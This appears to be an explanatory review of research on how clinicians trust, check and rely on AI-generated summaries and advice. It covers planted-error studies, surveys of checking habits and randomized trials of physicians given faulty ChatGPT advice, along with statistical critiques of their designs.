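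The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo to help generate a year of data on physical activity, blood pressure, sleep and sedentary time for each of six invented patients. Each participant reviewed three patients with charts alone and three with charts and AI summaries, in random order, and adjusted a ready-made exercise plan for each. Each review took about five to seven minutes. Participants then rated their confidence in the plan and, if they had seen a summary, gave a single rating of their trust in its accuracy, reliability and clinical appropriateness. After each set of three patients, they filled in standard questionnaires on workload and usability.

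GPT-4 Turbo also wrote the summaries. For the one covering all the data, it received the patient's age, sex and diagnosis along with the readings. This comes close to a combined summary of wearable and health-record data, but the model had no medication list, laboratory results or clinical notes. The model was instructed to write three to four sentences within 200 characters, or roughly 35 words. It received ten values per day, or 3,650 for a full year, so it had to leave out nearly everything. Its instructions were to focus on trends and anomalies, but they didn't specify which ones mattered most for the patient.

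The synthetic data were also cleaner than real data, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully reproduce real noise and gaps. The study therefore provides little evidence about how professionals handle a summary of data from a watch that was not worn for half the month.

### The ratings

| Measure | Scale | With summaries | Without summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the summary | 1 to 5 | 4.27 | – |
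| Confidence in the plan | 1 to 5 | 4.38 | 4.27 |
| Workload (NASA Task Load Index) | 0 to 100, lower is better | 24.53 | 27.40 |
| Usability (System Usability Scale) | 0 to 100, higher is better | 90.63 | 85.94 |

The differences in workload and usability were not statistically significant, and confidence was about the same with and without summaries. The summaries may still have had an effect, because sixteen people are too few to reveal a small or medium difference, and participants had little need for a shortcut without a strict time limit. In the interviews, 15 of the 16 described the summaries as valuable.

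Similar confidence also doesn't show that people relied on the same information. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of research on clinicians and AI, warns that behaviour can change while self-reported confidence stays the same. A professional could feel equally sure of a plan based on twelve charts and one based on a single paragraph.

Participants who trusted a summary more tended to be more confident in their plan (correlation 0.46, p = 0.001). The researchers suggest that reliance increased with trust, but they did not measure reliance. To do so, they would have had to show that the summaries changed the plans, for example by comparing plans made after different summaries of the same patient.

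The p-value is probably too small as well. This is an inference from the reported numbers. The usual test converts a correlation *r* from *n* independent pairs of ratings into

t = r × √((n − 2) ÷ (1 − r²))

Sixteen participants each rated three summaries, which gives 48 pairs of trust and confidence ratings. With *n* = 48, the correlation has a *t* of 3.51 and a p-value of 0.001, as reported. But ratings from the same person tend to resemble each other. With *n* = 16, the same correlation has a *t* of 1.94 and a p-value of about 0.07, which is not significant by the usual standard. An analysis that accounts for repeated ratings would probably give a result between the two. The researchers list such a method among their analyses, but they report a plain correlation for trust and confidence.

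Repeated ratings can also make trust and confidence correlate for reasons unrelated to the summaries. If one participant answers 5 to every question and another answers 4, the two ratings will correlate even though neither participant's confidence depended on what the summary said.

### Reading the summary first

Many participants no longer started by scanning all the charts when a summary was on the screen. They read the summary first, then looked at particular charts to confirm it. One was glad not to have to make a summary "in my head". Another expected to spend less time on the data and more on the patient, and said their eyes would be "more focused on confirming it".

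This habit saves time and involves some checking, but it catches false statements better than omissions. Suppose a patient's sleep fell from seven hours a night to five in November, and the summary covers only activity and blood pressure. A reader checking the summary will look at the activity and blood pressure charts, find both statements correct, and have no reason to look at sleep. A reader who started with the charts might have noticed the fall before seeing the summary.

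The researchers give no count of the participants who read this way or of what they noticed as a result. Future studies could ask participants about this. A questionnaire in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), for example, distinguishes people who do a task themselves and then compare their answer with the AI's from people who look at the AI's suggestion first and then verify it.

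In most laboratory research on reliance, participants make their own decision before they see the AI's advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, and 20 of them used this order. Participants in those 20 studies had an opinion to compare with the advice. A professional who starts with the summary does not, so the results may underestimate over-trust in summaries. However, 20 of the 22 studies also tested novices instead of people with relevant expertise, which could bias the results in either direction.

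Comments from two participants suggest that the habit could go further outside the study. One would consider skipping the raw data altogether if a chat tool could answer questions about it. Another, who could already interpret the charts, thought the summaries would be more useful to doctors who find them difficult to read. Those doctors would be the least able to tell when a summary was wrong.

### A wrong blood pressure stage

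One participant noticed that a summary had assigned a stage of hypertension to a patient whose readings did not meet the cut-offs. The participant still found the summaries helpful and said only that the model needed fine-tuning.

The cause of the error is unclear. The instructions for blood pressure summaries defined stage 1 as 130–139 systolic or 80–89 diastolic, and stage 2 as at least 140 or 90, so the model may have misapplied the definitions it was given. The participant may instead have been using different definitions, since European guidelines diagnose hypertension only at clinic readings of 140/90 or higher. In that case, the summary followed its instructions but could still mislead a reader who assumed the European definition.

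A stage is easy to check because the summary names it and the chart shows the readings. The researchers do not report how many other participants saw the same kind of error and accepted it, so we cannot estimate the detection rate from this one catch.

The researchers later checked 184 averages in the summaries against the data. For each one, they calculated

difference = |average in the summary − average in the data| ÷ average in the data

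| Data | Mean difference | Median difference | Averages checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate activity | 10.72% | 1.98% | 31 |
| Vigorous activity | 10.46% | 2.54% | 26 |
| Sedentary time | 1.72% | 0.00% | 35 |
| Sleep quality | 1.58% | 3.33% | 13 |
| Systolic pressure | 0.76% | 0.24% | 24 |
| Sleep duration | 0.52% | 0.31% | 31 |
| Diastolic pressure | 0.41% | 0.21% | 24 |
| All | 3.96% | 0.47% | 184 |

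The overall mean error was low, at 3.96%, but the errors were concentrated in moderate and vigorous activity, the data a professional would rely on most when adjusting an exercise plan. These categories made up 31% of the averages but 83% of the total error. Their median errors were only about 2%, so most of these averages were nearly right and a few must have been far off.

The check started from the averages stated in each summary, so it could not detect omissions. A summary that ignored a month of high blood pressure would not be penalized. The constructed summary that hid a fall of 22 beats a minute after a dose change would show a difference of only 0.8%. The check could also miss a wrong blood pressure stage, because a summary that correctly reported an average of 128/76 but mislabeled it stage 1 hypertension would show a difference of zero.

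### Why a trust rating cannot show over-trust

Trust is an attitude that people can report on a scale, while reliance is behaviour that others can observe. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) takes this distinction from Lee and See's earlier work on automation. That work also introduced calibrated trust, which *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) describes as trust that matches how trustworthy the system is. A trust rating doesn't measure the system's trustworthiness, so it can't show on its own whether trust is calibrated. The cardiac study's rating of 4.27 out of 5 was slightly too low if every summary was sound and complete, but much too high if a third of them left out something important.

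Knowing the overall error rate would help, but not enough. Suppose two readers each rate four summaries, one of which is faulty.

| | Sound | Sound | Sound | Faulty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Reader B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4.0 |

Readers A and B have the same average trust, but only Reader B distinguishes the faulty summary from the others. To detect this difference, researchers must know which summaries are faulty and show each reader both kinds. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes the usual test of whether trust is appropriate, which is to vary how trustworthy the tool is and measure how much people rely on it. Researchers can vary the trustworthiness of summaries by planting errors in them.

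Readers may act on faulty output even when they trust it less. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) describes a study in which 59 nurses and 9 physicians evaluated AI recommendations on fictional written cases. Each person saw 10 correct and 11 deliberately incorrect recommendations, accepted or rejected each one, and rated it from 1 to 7 on three questions about trust, transparency and willingness to act. After adjustment for other factors, the average rating was about 0.8 points lower for incorrect recommendations. Yet participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected 16% of the correct ones (112 of 680).

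On average, the participants could tell good advice from bad, but not well enough to reject most of the bad advice. A researcher with only the ratings would have missed that second finding. The 50% figure should not be applied directly to clinical practice. The participants came from an online panel, and the study did not independently verify their credentials. Most were nurses judging diagnoses, and more than half of the advice was wrong, which would be unusual in a working product. Because the texts were recommendations rather than summaries, the study also doesn't show how readers respond to a missing fact.

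Professionals do not always rely too much on AI. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an experiment in which dermatologists who were initially wrong switched to correct AI advice in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When they were initially right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%). They had formed an opinion before seeing the advice and were judging a question in their own specialty. A cardiologist reading a summary of a year of data she has never seen has neither protection against a missing reading because, however skilled she is, she does not yet have a view of what the data contain.

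### What professionals say about checking AI text

The most direct evidence on everyday checking of AI output comes from *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026), a survey at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, and its affiliated university. The researchers invited 315 health professionals between January and March 2026 and analysed answers from 126 physicians, residents, nurses and public health specialists. Of these, 56 had used generative AI for clinical documents at least weekly during the previous three months, mostly ChatGPT for referral letters and discharge letters or summaries. The survey did not ask about wearable data, so it applies only to the health-record part of a combined summary.

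The regular users estimated that they checked 70.3% of the AI text line by line before entering it into the record, and 36 of the 56 (64%) had found at least one clinically relevant error. Their average trust in the accuracy of AI text was only 44 out of 100, and 73% were concerned about factual errors, nearly the same share as among the other respondents. People who use a tool every week and worry about its errors can evidently still leave part of its output unchecked.

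The 70.3% figure comes from a question asking respondents what percentage of the AI text they used they had checked "line by line against the source information". Someone who checks seven letters in ten completely and someone who checks 70% of every letter could both answer 70%, but the risks differ. The second person may skip the routine parts and concentrate on drug doses, which would be a reasonable use of limited time. Stoiacovici and colleagues note that the survey cannot distinguish such selective checking from complacency.

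The error figure counts users who found at least one error, so someone who found one in 500 letters counts the same as someone who finds one every day. It also leaves out errors that users didn't notice, so the 20 users who had found none may have had better output or may have missed the errors. They reported checking less of their text (63.5%, compared with 74.1% among those who had found an error). Finding an error may make people check more, though checking more also gives them more chances to find one.

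Users with higher trust tended to check less, with a correlation of −0.31, though the confidence interval of −0.53 to −0.06 allows for a very weak relationship. The result fits the idea that trust leads people to check less, but part of the correlation comes from how the questionnaire measured trust. Two of the five questions in the trust score were about checking. One asked whether the respondent would trust an AI-drafted discharge summary after a brief read-through, and the other asked whether AI output needs checking word by word. People who think less checking is necessary therefore score higher on trust by definition.

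These answers are all self-reported, and few professionals like to admit putting unchecked text into a patient's record, so the true share of checked text may be lower than 70%. Self-reports about AI can be wrong in other ways, as with the time savings physicians reported in the Stanford pilot. A hospital could test the 70% figure by recording whether users open the source notes before approving a draft, although opening a note doesn't prove that someone read it. Only 46% of those invited in Timișoara returned the questionnaire, and people interested in AI may have been more likely to respond.

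Other professionals describe more thorough checking. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, most family doctors who used a tool that summarizes consultations said they had to review and adjust nearly every summary. Several noticed that the summaries occasionally omitted essential information or risk factors, and one kept making his own notes because he could not rely on the tool. Like the physicians in the Stanford pilot, these doctors could compare the summary with their own memory of the patient.

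A later reader lacks that memory. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* analyses online discussions among clinicians. A rehabilitation clinician started one of them after receiving an AI-generated discharge summary from another hospital. The summary was well written and listed the medications the patient had started, but it omitted why the hospital had chosen a particular dose of an anticonvulsant, a drug that prevents seizures, and whether the patient had had a seizure. Checking each listed drug against the medication record would not have exposed these omissions. The summary was useful only to a reader who could tell that the reasoning was missing and find it in the source records.

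## How many planted errors physicians let through

Planting errors in a text lets researchers count the ones readers miss, which a survey cannot do. Joshua Biro and colleagues did this in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, which appeared in the journal npj Digital Medicine in April 2025. They gave physicians AI-drafted replies to patients, some of which contained a serious error. The physicians sent about two-thirds of the faulty replies with the error still in them. The study used short replies, not summaries of records or sensor data, so it shows how physicians check AI drafts in general.

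### Four faulty replies among eighteen

The study was a simulation with 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*. Each physician read 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and could edit the reply before "sending" it. Four drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

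| Error in the draft | Kind |
|---|---|
| A typo in the name of a medication | False statement |
| Outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination | False statement |
| No recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot | Omission |
| No recognition of diabetic ketoacidosis in a child, whose symptoms the draft put down to a stomach bug | Omission |

Diabetic ketoacidosis is a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood that happens when the body lacks insulin. The reply about it contained general advice on stomach viruses, so it also implied a wrong diagnosis.

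With these two omissions, the warning signs were in the patient's message, directly beside the draft, and the physician had to recognize what they meant. If a combined summary left out a heart rate of 38, the cardiologist would have to find it among thousands of readings, but she would recognize it as soon as she saw it.

The researchers checked whether each physician's edits removed the error before the reply went out, so changing only the greeting on the ketoacidosis reply would not have counted as a correction.

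### From physicians to miss rates

Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, according to the medical reference service epocrates. That is a miss rate of 13 ÷ 20 = 65% to 15 ÷ 20 = 75%. Medical Economics adds that 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts without any edits, or 7 to 9 physicians per draft. Subtracting one range from the other gives a rough picture of what happened to each faulty draft:

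| What the physicians did | Number out of 20 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removed the error | 5 to 7 | 25% to 35% |
| Edited the draft but left the error in | 4 to 8 | 20% to 40% |
| Sent the draft unedited | 7 to 9 | 35% to 45% |

As the middle row shows, roughly a third to a half of the physicians who missed an error in a draft had changed something else in the same one, so hospitals can't treat an edit as proof that a physician checked the draft.

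The 20 physicians had 80 chances to catch an error (20 × 4). PcMED Project reports that they missed 66.6% on average, or about 53 of the 80. This is slightly inconsistent with the published counts for each error, which add up to at least 54 misses, or 67.5%. Only five physicians flagged the ketoacidosis omission, so 15 missed it, and at least 13 missed each of the other three errors. The gap is too small to affect the conclusion. One physician corrected all four errors, and the other 19 averaged little more than one correction each.

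Afterwards, 75% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were safe to use, and 90% said they trusted them. Only one physician had caught every error, so at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe had sent an uncorrected error to a fictitious patient. They were asked about all 18 drafts, most of which were sound, so a favourable answer is understandable.

### How far the result carries

Twenty physicians are too few for precise miss rates. For an error that 13 of 20 missed, the 95% confidence interval runs from 43% to 82%, and for one that 15 of 20 missed, from 53% to 89%, so we can't tell from this study which of the four errors was hardest to spot. These intervals also account only for which physicians were sampled. A different set of four errors could have produced quite different rates, and testing more physicians on the same four wouldn't show how different.

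We also can't attribute every miss to over-trust, because all the physicians worked from drafts and we don't know how many would have overlooked the ketoacidosis if they had written the reply themselves. Biro and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including automation bias, fatigue and a tendency to stop considering other diagnoses once the AI offers a plausible one. To separate these causes from ordinary diagnostic error, researchers need a comparison group that gets no AI text or correct AI text, as in the randomized trials of wrong AI advice.

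Errors were also probably more frequent, at 4 in 18 (22%), than in a good product. For comparison, *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework for Precise and Efficient Radiology Report* (2025) describes an automated proofreader that found 14 true errors in 1,000 radiology reports (1.4%), though it may have missed others.

Frequency matters because people tend to watch a reliable system less closely. Biro and colleagues think that even in their simulation, physicians may have become less vigilant because most drafts were sound. If so, physicians would miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer, and the two-thirds figure would be too optimistic for everyday work. The study used only one error frequency, so it could not test this. Researchers could test it by giving one group the four faulty drafts among 18 and another group the same four among 90.

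The artificial setting could bias the result in either direction. Physicians who know that researchers will read their replies may take more care than usual, or less because no real child will be harmed. In practice, they might know the patient, but they would also face interruptions. An artificial setting is hard to avoid because it would be unethical to send a real parent a reply that mistakes ketoacidosis for a stomach bug. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI in Patient Portal* argues for testing message tools in an isolated environment for similar patient safety reasons.

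### What other readers caught

Two other studies give detection rates for people, under easier conditions.

| Study | Errors | Task | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Two false statements and two omissions in replies to patients | Review and edit each reply | 25% to 35% per error |
| Bedi and colleagues | Omissions in visit notes and hospital summaries | Highlight what is missing, with the source at hand | 50.4% |
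| Shen and colleagues | Missing words in radiology reports | Find errors within the report | 42% to 92%, depending on the reader |

The middle study is the closest to a combined summary. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, had three clinicians complete 75 reviews of AI summaries, 38 of them without software that flagged possible omissions. In those 38 reviews, the clinicians highlighted 50.4% of the important omissions. They knew they were looking for missing content, had the source text, and averaged 11.4 minutes per review. A physician preparing for an appointment may have the source text but wouldn't have that much time or know to look for omissions, so 50.4% is probably near the upper end of what to expect in practice.

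However, some of the apparent misses may be disagreements about what was important. Bedi and colleagues used GPT-5 to label omissions rather than planting them, with a human-written summary as a guide to what mattered. On an agreement score where 1 is perfect, GPT-5's omission labels matched clinicians' at 0.80 for hospital summaries and 0.66 for visit notes. Two clinicians matched each other at only 0.85 and 0.72. A reader who found every omission she considered important would therefore still have scored below 100%.

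The 37 reviews with software flags offer some evidence on whether help makes readers less careful. The flags covered 56.7% of the omissions, and the clinicians found a further 22.3%. That is about half of the omissions the software missed (22.3 ÷ 43.3 = 51.5%), almost the same share as without help. This calculation is rough because it divides one average by another, and the omissions the software missed may have been easier or harder to find than the rest. With only three readers, the result is at most a hopeful sign that flags don't make readers less careful.

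The radiology figures come from Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that their twelve readers found an average of 61.8% of the omissions detectable from the report alone. A missing word can leave a visible gap, as in "the left kidney is normal in and position", but a summary that leaves out three slow nights has no such gap. The safety of a faulty text also depends a good deal on who reads it, since the readers' detection rates ranged from 42% to 92%.

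For false statements alone, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites two physicians who were right 81% and 69% of the time when judging whether clinical texts contained an error. These accuracy figures also count the error-free texts that the physicians correctly passed. If half the texts were error-free, a reader who caught only 40% of the errors and never raised a false alarm would be right 70% of the time.

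### Whether people miss omissions more often

The physicians in the message study caught omissions and factual errors at about the same rate, a quarter to a third of each. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* takes this as a tentative sign that automated checkers, but not human readers, are markedly weaker on omissions. One would expect people to miss omissions more often than false statements, since an omission leaves nothing to look up. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) predicts this for clinicians who review AI notes, but does not measure it.

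The comparison rests on two errors of each kind, which is too few to settle the question, and the errors also differed greatly in other ways. A typo in a drug name is easy to skim past, while a possible blood clot is an emergency that physicians train to recognize. Physicians could also detect the omissions from a short message on the same screen. They might have caught far fewer if the evidence had been on page 40 of a record.

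A fairer comparison would use the same fact for both kinds of error, omission and false statement. Suppose the original summary of the woman with heart failure says her heart rate fell below 40 on three nights. One version would leave that sentence out, and the other would say her heart rate stayed above 60 every night. Researchers would randomly assign each reader one of the two versions. Any difference in how often readers caught the error would then come from the kind of error, not the importance of the fact.

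### Planting errors in a combined summary

Adapting the method to combined summaries would first require choosing errors by severity, which is hard because clinicians disagree about what matters. Lin and colleagues asked two clinicians to review ten possible omissions in each of 25 hospital summaries. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.64 omissions per summary, but both confirmed only 2.84. A reader who lets through an omission that experts disagree about has not clearly failed.

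Written criteria help graders agree on how important a clinical detail is. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* describes a benchmark that tests whether automated checkers notice when a fact has been removed from a clinical note. When two language models graded details for it without criteria, they agreed little better than chance (kappa 0.18). A different pair of models that used written criteria reached 0.66. An outside clinician applied the same criteria to a small sample and gave the same grade in 9 of 12 cases. For our patient, the slow nights after the dose increase would be graded critical and a missing step count would be graded minor.

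Researchers then plant the errors, both omissions and false statements. Deleting one sentence is often not enough to create an omission. In that benchmark, 44% of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note failed, mostly because the fact remained elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. A combined summary might report the slow nights in its heart-rate section and mention them again under medications. If the second mention stays, researchers should record the omission as partial, since a careful reader could still recover the fact.

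Readers also need summaries without planted errors. Ideally, each faulty summary has a clean version, and each reader sees only one of the two. Researchers must check the clean versions against the sources, because a summary without a planted error may still contain a real one. In the same benchmark, software flagged a supposedly complete note for omitting that the patient was 74. A physician confirmed the omission but did not consider the age critical, so the benchmark's researchers counted the flag as a false alarm.

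Next, the researchers should hide the study's purpose, because clinicians who know they are looking for errors will search harder than they would before an appointment. The researchers could ask them to prepare for a visit by correcting the summary and writing a short plan, and explain the real purpose afterwards. An ethics committee would have to approve this.

Finally, the researchers decide in advance what counts as a correction. In our example, a reader who adds the slow nights to the summary has corrected the omission. A reader who writes "monitor heart rate" in the plan has acted sensibly but may not have noticed the omission, so the scoring rules need to cover such cases. On a clean summary, an unsupported change to the clinical content counts as a false alarm, but a rewording does not.

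### Two readers who catch the same errors

In this constructed example, two physicians, Reader A and Reader B, each read 40 combined summaries, 10 with a planted error and 30 without. Each finds 6 of the 10 errors. Reader A also challenges 3 of the clean summaries, and Reader B challenges 15.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 6 ÷ 10 = 60% | 6 ÷ 10 = 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 3 ÷ 30 = 10% | 15 ÷ 30 = 50% |
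| Share of challenges that are correct | 6 ÷ 9 = 67% | 6 ÷ 21 = 29% |

A study that reported only detection would rate the two readers equal. Psychologists combine both rates in a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. A reader who cannot tell faulty summaries from sound ones has a d′ of 0. Reader A scores 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53. Reader B scores 0.25 − 0 = 0.25, which is barely better than challenging summaries at random.

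The difference grows when errors are rare. The proofreader found errors in 14 of every 1,000 radiology reports. If summaries were faulty at that rate, about one in 13 of Reader A's challenges would be correct, compared with only one in 60 of Reader B's.

A challenge should also count as a catch only if the reader names the error. Reader B challenges half of all clean summaries, so some of the six "catches" could be faulty summaries she challenged for an unrelated reason.

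### What edit and viewing logs can add

Detection rates show that a reader missed an error but not how. If the software records when a reader opens the source data and what she changes, researchers can distinguish several kinds of miss. For a summary that leaves out the slow nights, there are four possible patterns:

| Opened the heart-rate graph | Added the slow nights | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
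| Yes | Yes | She checked the data and found the omission |
| Yes | No | She overlooked the slow nights or thought them unimportant |
| No | Yes | She learned of them elsewhere, perhaps from a clinic note |
| No | No | She relied on the summary |

Only the last pattern clearly shows reliance on a faulty summary. The patterns also need different remedies. A better graph might help a reader who looked at it and noticed nothing wrong, but not one who never opened it.

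Viewing logs from the clean summaries are just as important. Readers who skip the graph for a clean summary save time without missing an error, while those who open every graph gain little from having a summary. The logs can also show that an omission was planted badly. Readers shouldn't be able to tell from the text that the slow nights are missing, so they should open the graph about equally often for the faulty summary and its clean version. If they open it more often for the faulty one, an awkward gap in the text has probably alerted them to the error.

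Edit logs need the same care, because some physicians edited faulty messages without removing the errors. Bedi and colleagues recorded highlights, edits and review time, but not whether clinicians accepted or rejected each software flag. The clinicians in their study edited invented sentences at similar rates whether or not the software had flagged them. Without a record of each decision, the researchers could not tell whether the clinicians had overlooked the flags or read them and disagreed.

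## Randomized trials of physicians given wrong AI advice

A randomized trial can show how wrong AI text changes physicians' decisions by giving one group correct advice and another group wrong advice about the same patients. The planted-error study, which counted the errors that physicians let through, could not show this. In a 2025 trial, wrong advice in half the cases lowered physicians' diagnostic scores by about 14 percentage points, even though they had all taken a course on questioning AI output. The trial used short written cases without wearable data or long records, so it is only indirect evidence about AI summaries that combine the two.

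### The trial in Pakistan

In the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues describe a trial they ran from June to August 2025 with 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. The physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six cases, with advice from ChatGPT-4o available alongside the usual references.

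Half the physicians received the model's advice unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases. According to the trial's registration, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and a trained doctor should have been able to identify them. Using the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it.

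For each case, the physicians listed possible diagnoses with the findings for and against them, chose a leading diagnosis and proposed next steps. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Raw gap | Adjusted gap (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
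| Leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The reported 14.0 points is larger than the raw gap of 11.6 because it comes from a statistical model that adjusts for other differences in the data. With 22 physicians per group, one group can easily have more of the stronger physicians by chance. If the physicians who got the faulty advice would have scored 2.4 points higher than the others with the same advice, the raw gap would understate the effect by 2.4 points, and adjustment would bring it to 14.0. The choice of figure hardly affects the conclusion, since 11.6 is well within the confidence interval.

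### What a gap in scores reveals about reliance

If no physician had followed the wrong advice, the two groups should have scored about the same. The difference in scores therefore measures the effect of relying on the AI, without asking physicians how much they trust it. It does not directly show how often they followed a wrong suggestion, but the leading diagnoses allow a rough estimate.

If every physician answered all six cases, each group gave 132 leading diagnoses, and the 14.4-point gap equals about 19 extra wrong diagnoses in the group with faulty advice. An answer could receive half marks, but the reported standard deviations are close to the maximum possible, so nearly every answer must have received full marks or none. Only 66 of that group's cases came with wrong advice. If the errors did not worsen diagnoses in the other 66, wrong advice turned a correct diagnosis into a wrong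 one in about 19 of 66 cases, or 29%. If the physicians read only 70% of the faulty advice, the share rises to about 41% of the cases in which they read it.

The assumption about the other 66 cases may be wrong, because a physician who spots an error in one case may start to doubt correct advice in the next. Some of the gap would then come from too little trust in the advice.

The size of the gap also depends on the scoring. According to the AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), an earlier registration of the same trial, the leading diagnosis earned up to 2 points. Each of the three possible diagnoses earned 1 point, with up to 2 more for the findings supporting it and up to 2 for the findings against it. Each of the three next steps earned up to 2. If the supporting findings for each diagnosis were scored as one item and the opposing findings as another, the maximum score was 23,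 and the leading diagnosis accounted for 9%. Giving it more weight would probably have produced a larger gap from the same answers.

Other tasks have produced larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review reports that inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Experience evidently helps, but even the very experienced readers, who did best, fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

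### No group worked without AI

Every physician in the 2025 trial had access to ChatGPT-4o, so the trial compares wrong advice with correct advice, and never with no advice. The gap can combine two effects:

gap = (score with correct advice − score alone) + (score alone − score with faulty advice)

The first bracket is the help that correct advice gives. The second is the harm that faulty advice does compared with working alone, and it can be negative. Two invented values for the missing score show how much depends on it:

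| Score alone (invented) | Help from correct advice | Harm from faulty advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.9 points | 6.7 points | 11.6 points |
| 60% | 24.9 points | −13.3 points | 11.6 points |

The trial's results are consistent with the partly faulty advice having either harmed or helped the physicians overall. The advice made them worse if they would have scored 80% alone, but still left them better off if they would have scored 60%, because half of it was correct.

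An earlier trial in Pakistan makes the second possibility plausible. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians completed up to six cases each, some with a language model and some with conventional resources only. Those with the model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without it. But the 42.6% cannot simply serve as the missing score for physicians without a model in the 2025 trial. Physicians given error-free advice in the 2025 trial scored 84.9%, well above the 71.4% in the Pakistan trial, so the cases, the scoring or the physicians must have differed.

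In the earlier trial, the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. The physicians must have rejected or overlooked some of its good advice, so relying too little on it also lowered their scores.

Wrong advice can leave people worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered the accuracy of 223 health professionals below their unaided baseline. Including a group without AI is also practical, since Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, compared physicians using a language model with physicians using conventional resources.

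In *Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models*, Rodman and Zwaan (2026) want studies to test whether a physician and an AI together reason better than the physician alone. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, similarly argue that studies built around trust, reliance and task performance often fail to capture when AI is useful to clinicians. Their arguments make sense for a hospital deciding whether to buy a tool, but a hospital that already uses one still needs to know how much harm a wrong output does.

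### Whether the result is automation bias

Qazi and colleagues attribute the lower scores to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information harms reasoning whatever its source. A misleading referral letter may also lead a physician to the wrong diagnosis, but that would not be automation bias. On this view, the trial shows that wrong information harms diagnosis, but not that the harm is specific to AI.

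The objection is sound as far as the design goes. Both groups knew that their advice came from ChatGPT, so the source never varied and cannot explain the difference between them. To test the source, researchers would need two more groups who read exactly the same correct and faulty texts but believe that a colleague wrote them. They would then compare the drop in scores under each label. These invented results show how to interpret the comparison:

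| Drop with the AI label | Drop with the colleague label | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 14 points | The wrong information explains the whole drop |
| 14 points | 6 points | The AI label adds 8 points, as automation bias would |
| 14 points | 20 points | Physicians are more sceptical of AI than of colleagues |

Equal drops would mean only that the problem is not specific to machines. The physicians might still have relied on the advice too much, because people can defer too much to a colleague as well. A fifth group with no advice would show how much of each drop comes from the harm done by wrong advice and how much from losing the help of correct advice.

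The physicians accepted wrong content that they should have been able to reject, which is over-trust whichever side of this dispute is right. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy. A warning about AI should help if physicians trust advice more because it comes from an AI, but it may do little if they are bad at discarding any plausible idea once they have read it.

There is also a practical reason to fix AI advice despite the objection. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, a Springer Nature Communities post by researchers whose study found that physicians failed to filter out inaccurate advice, points out that nobody can regulate the advice doctors give one another. The design of an AI system, however, can be changed.

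### Physicians who did not learn from outcomes

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians stop trusting an AI system once they see it fail. They ran two online experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classed 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

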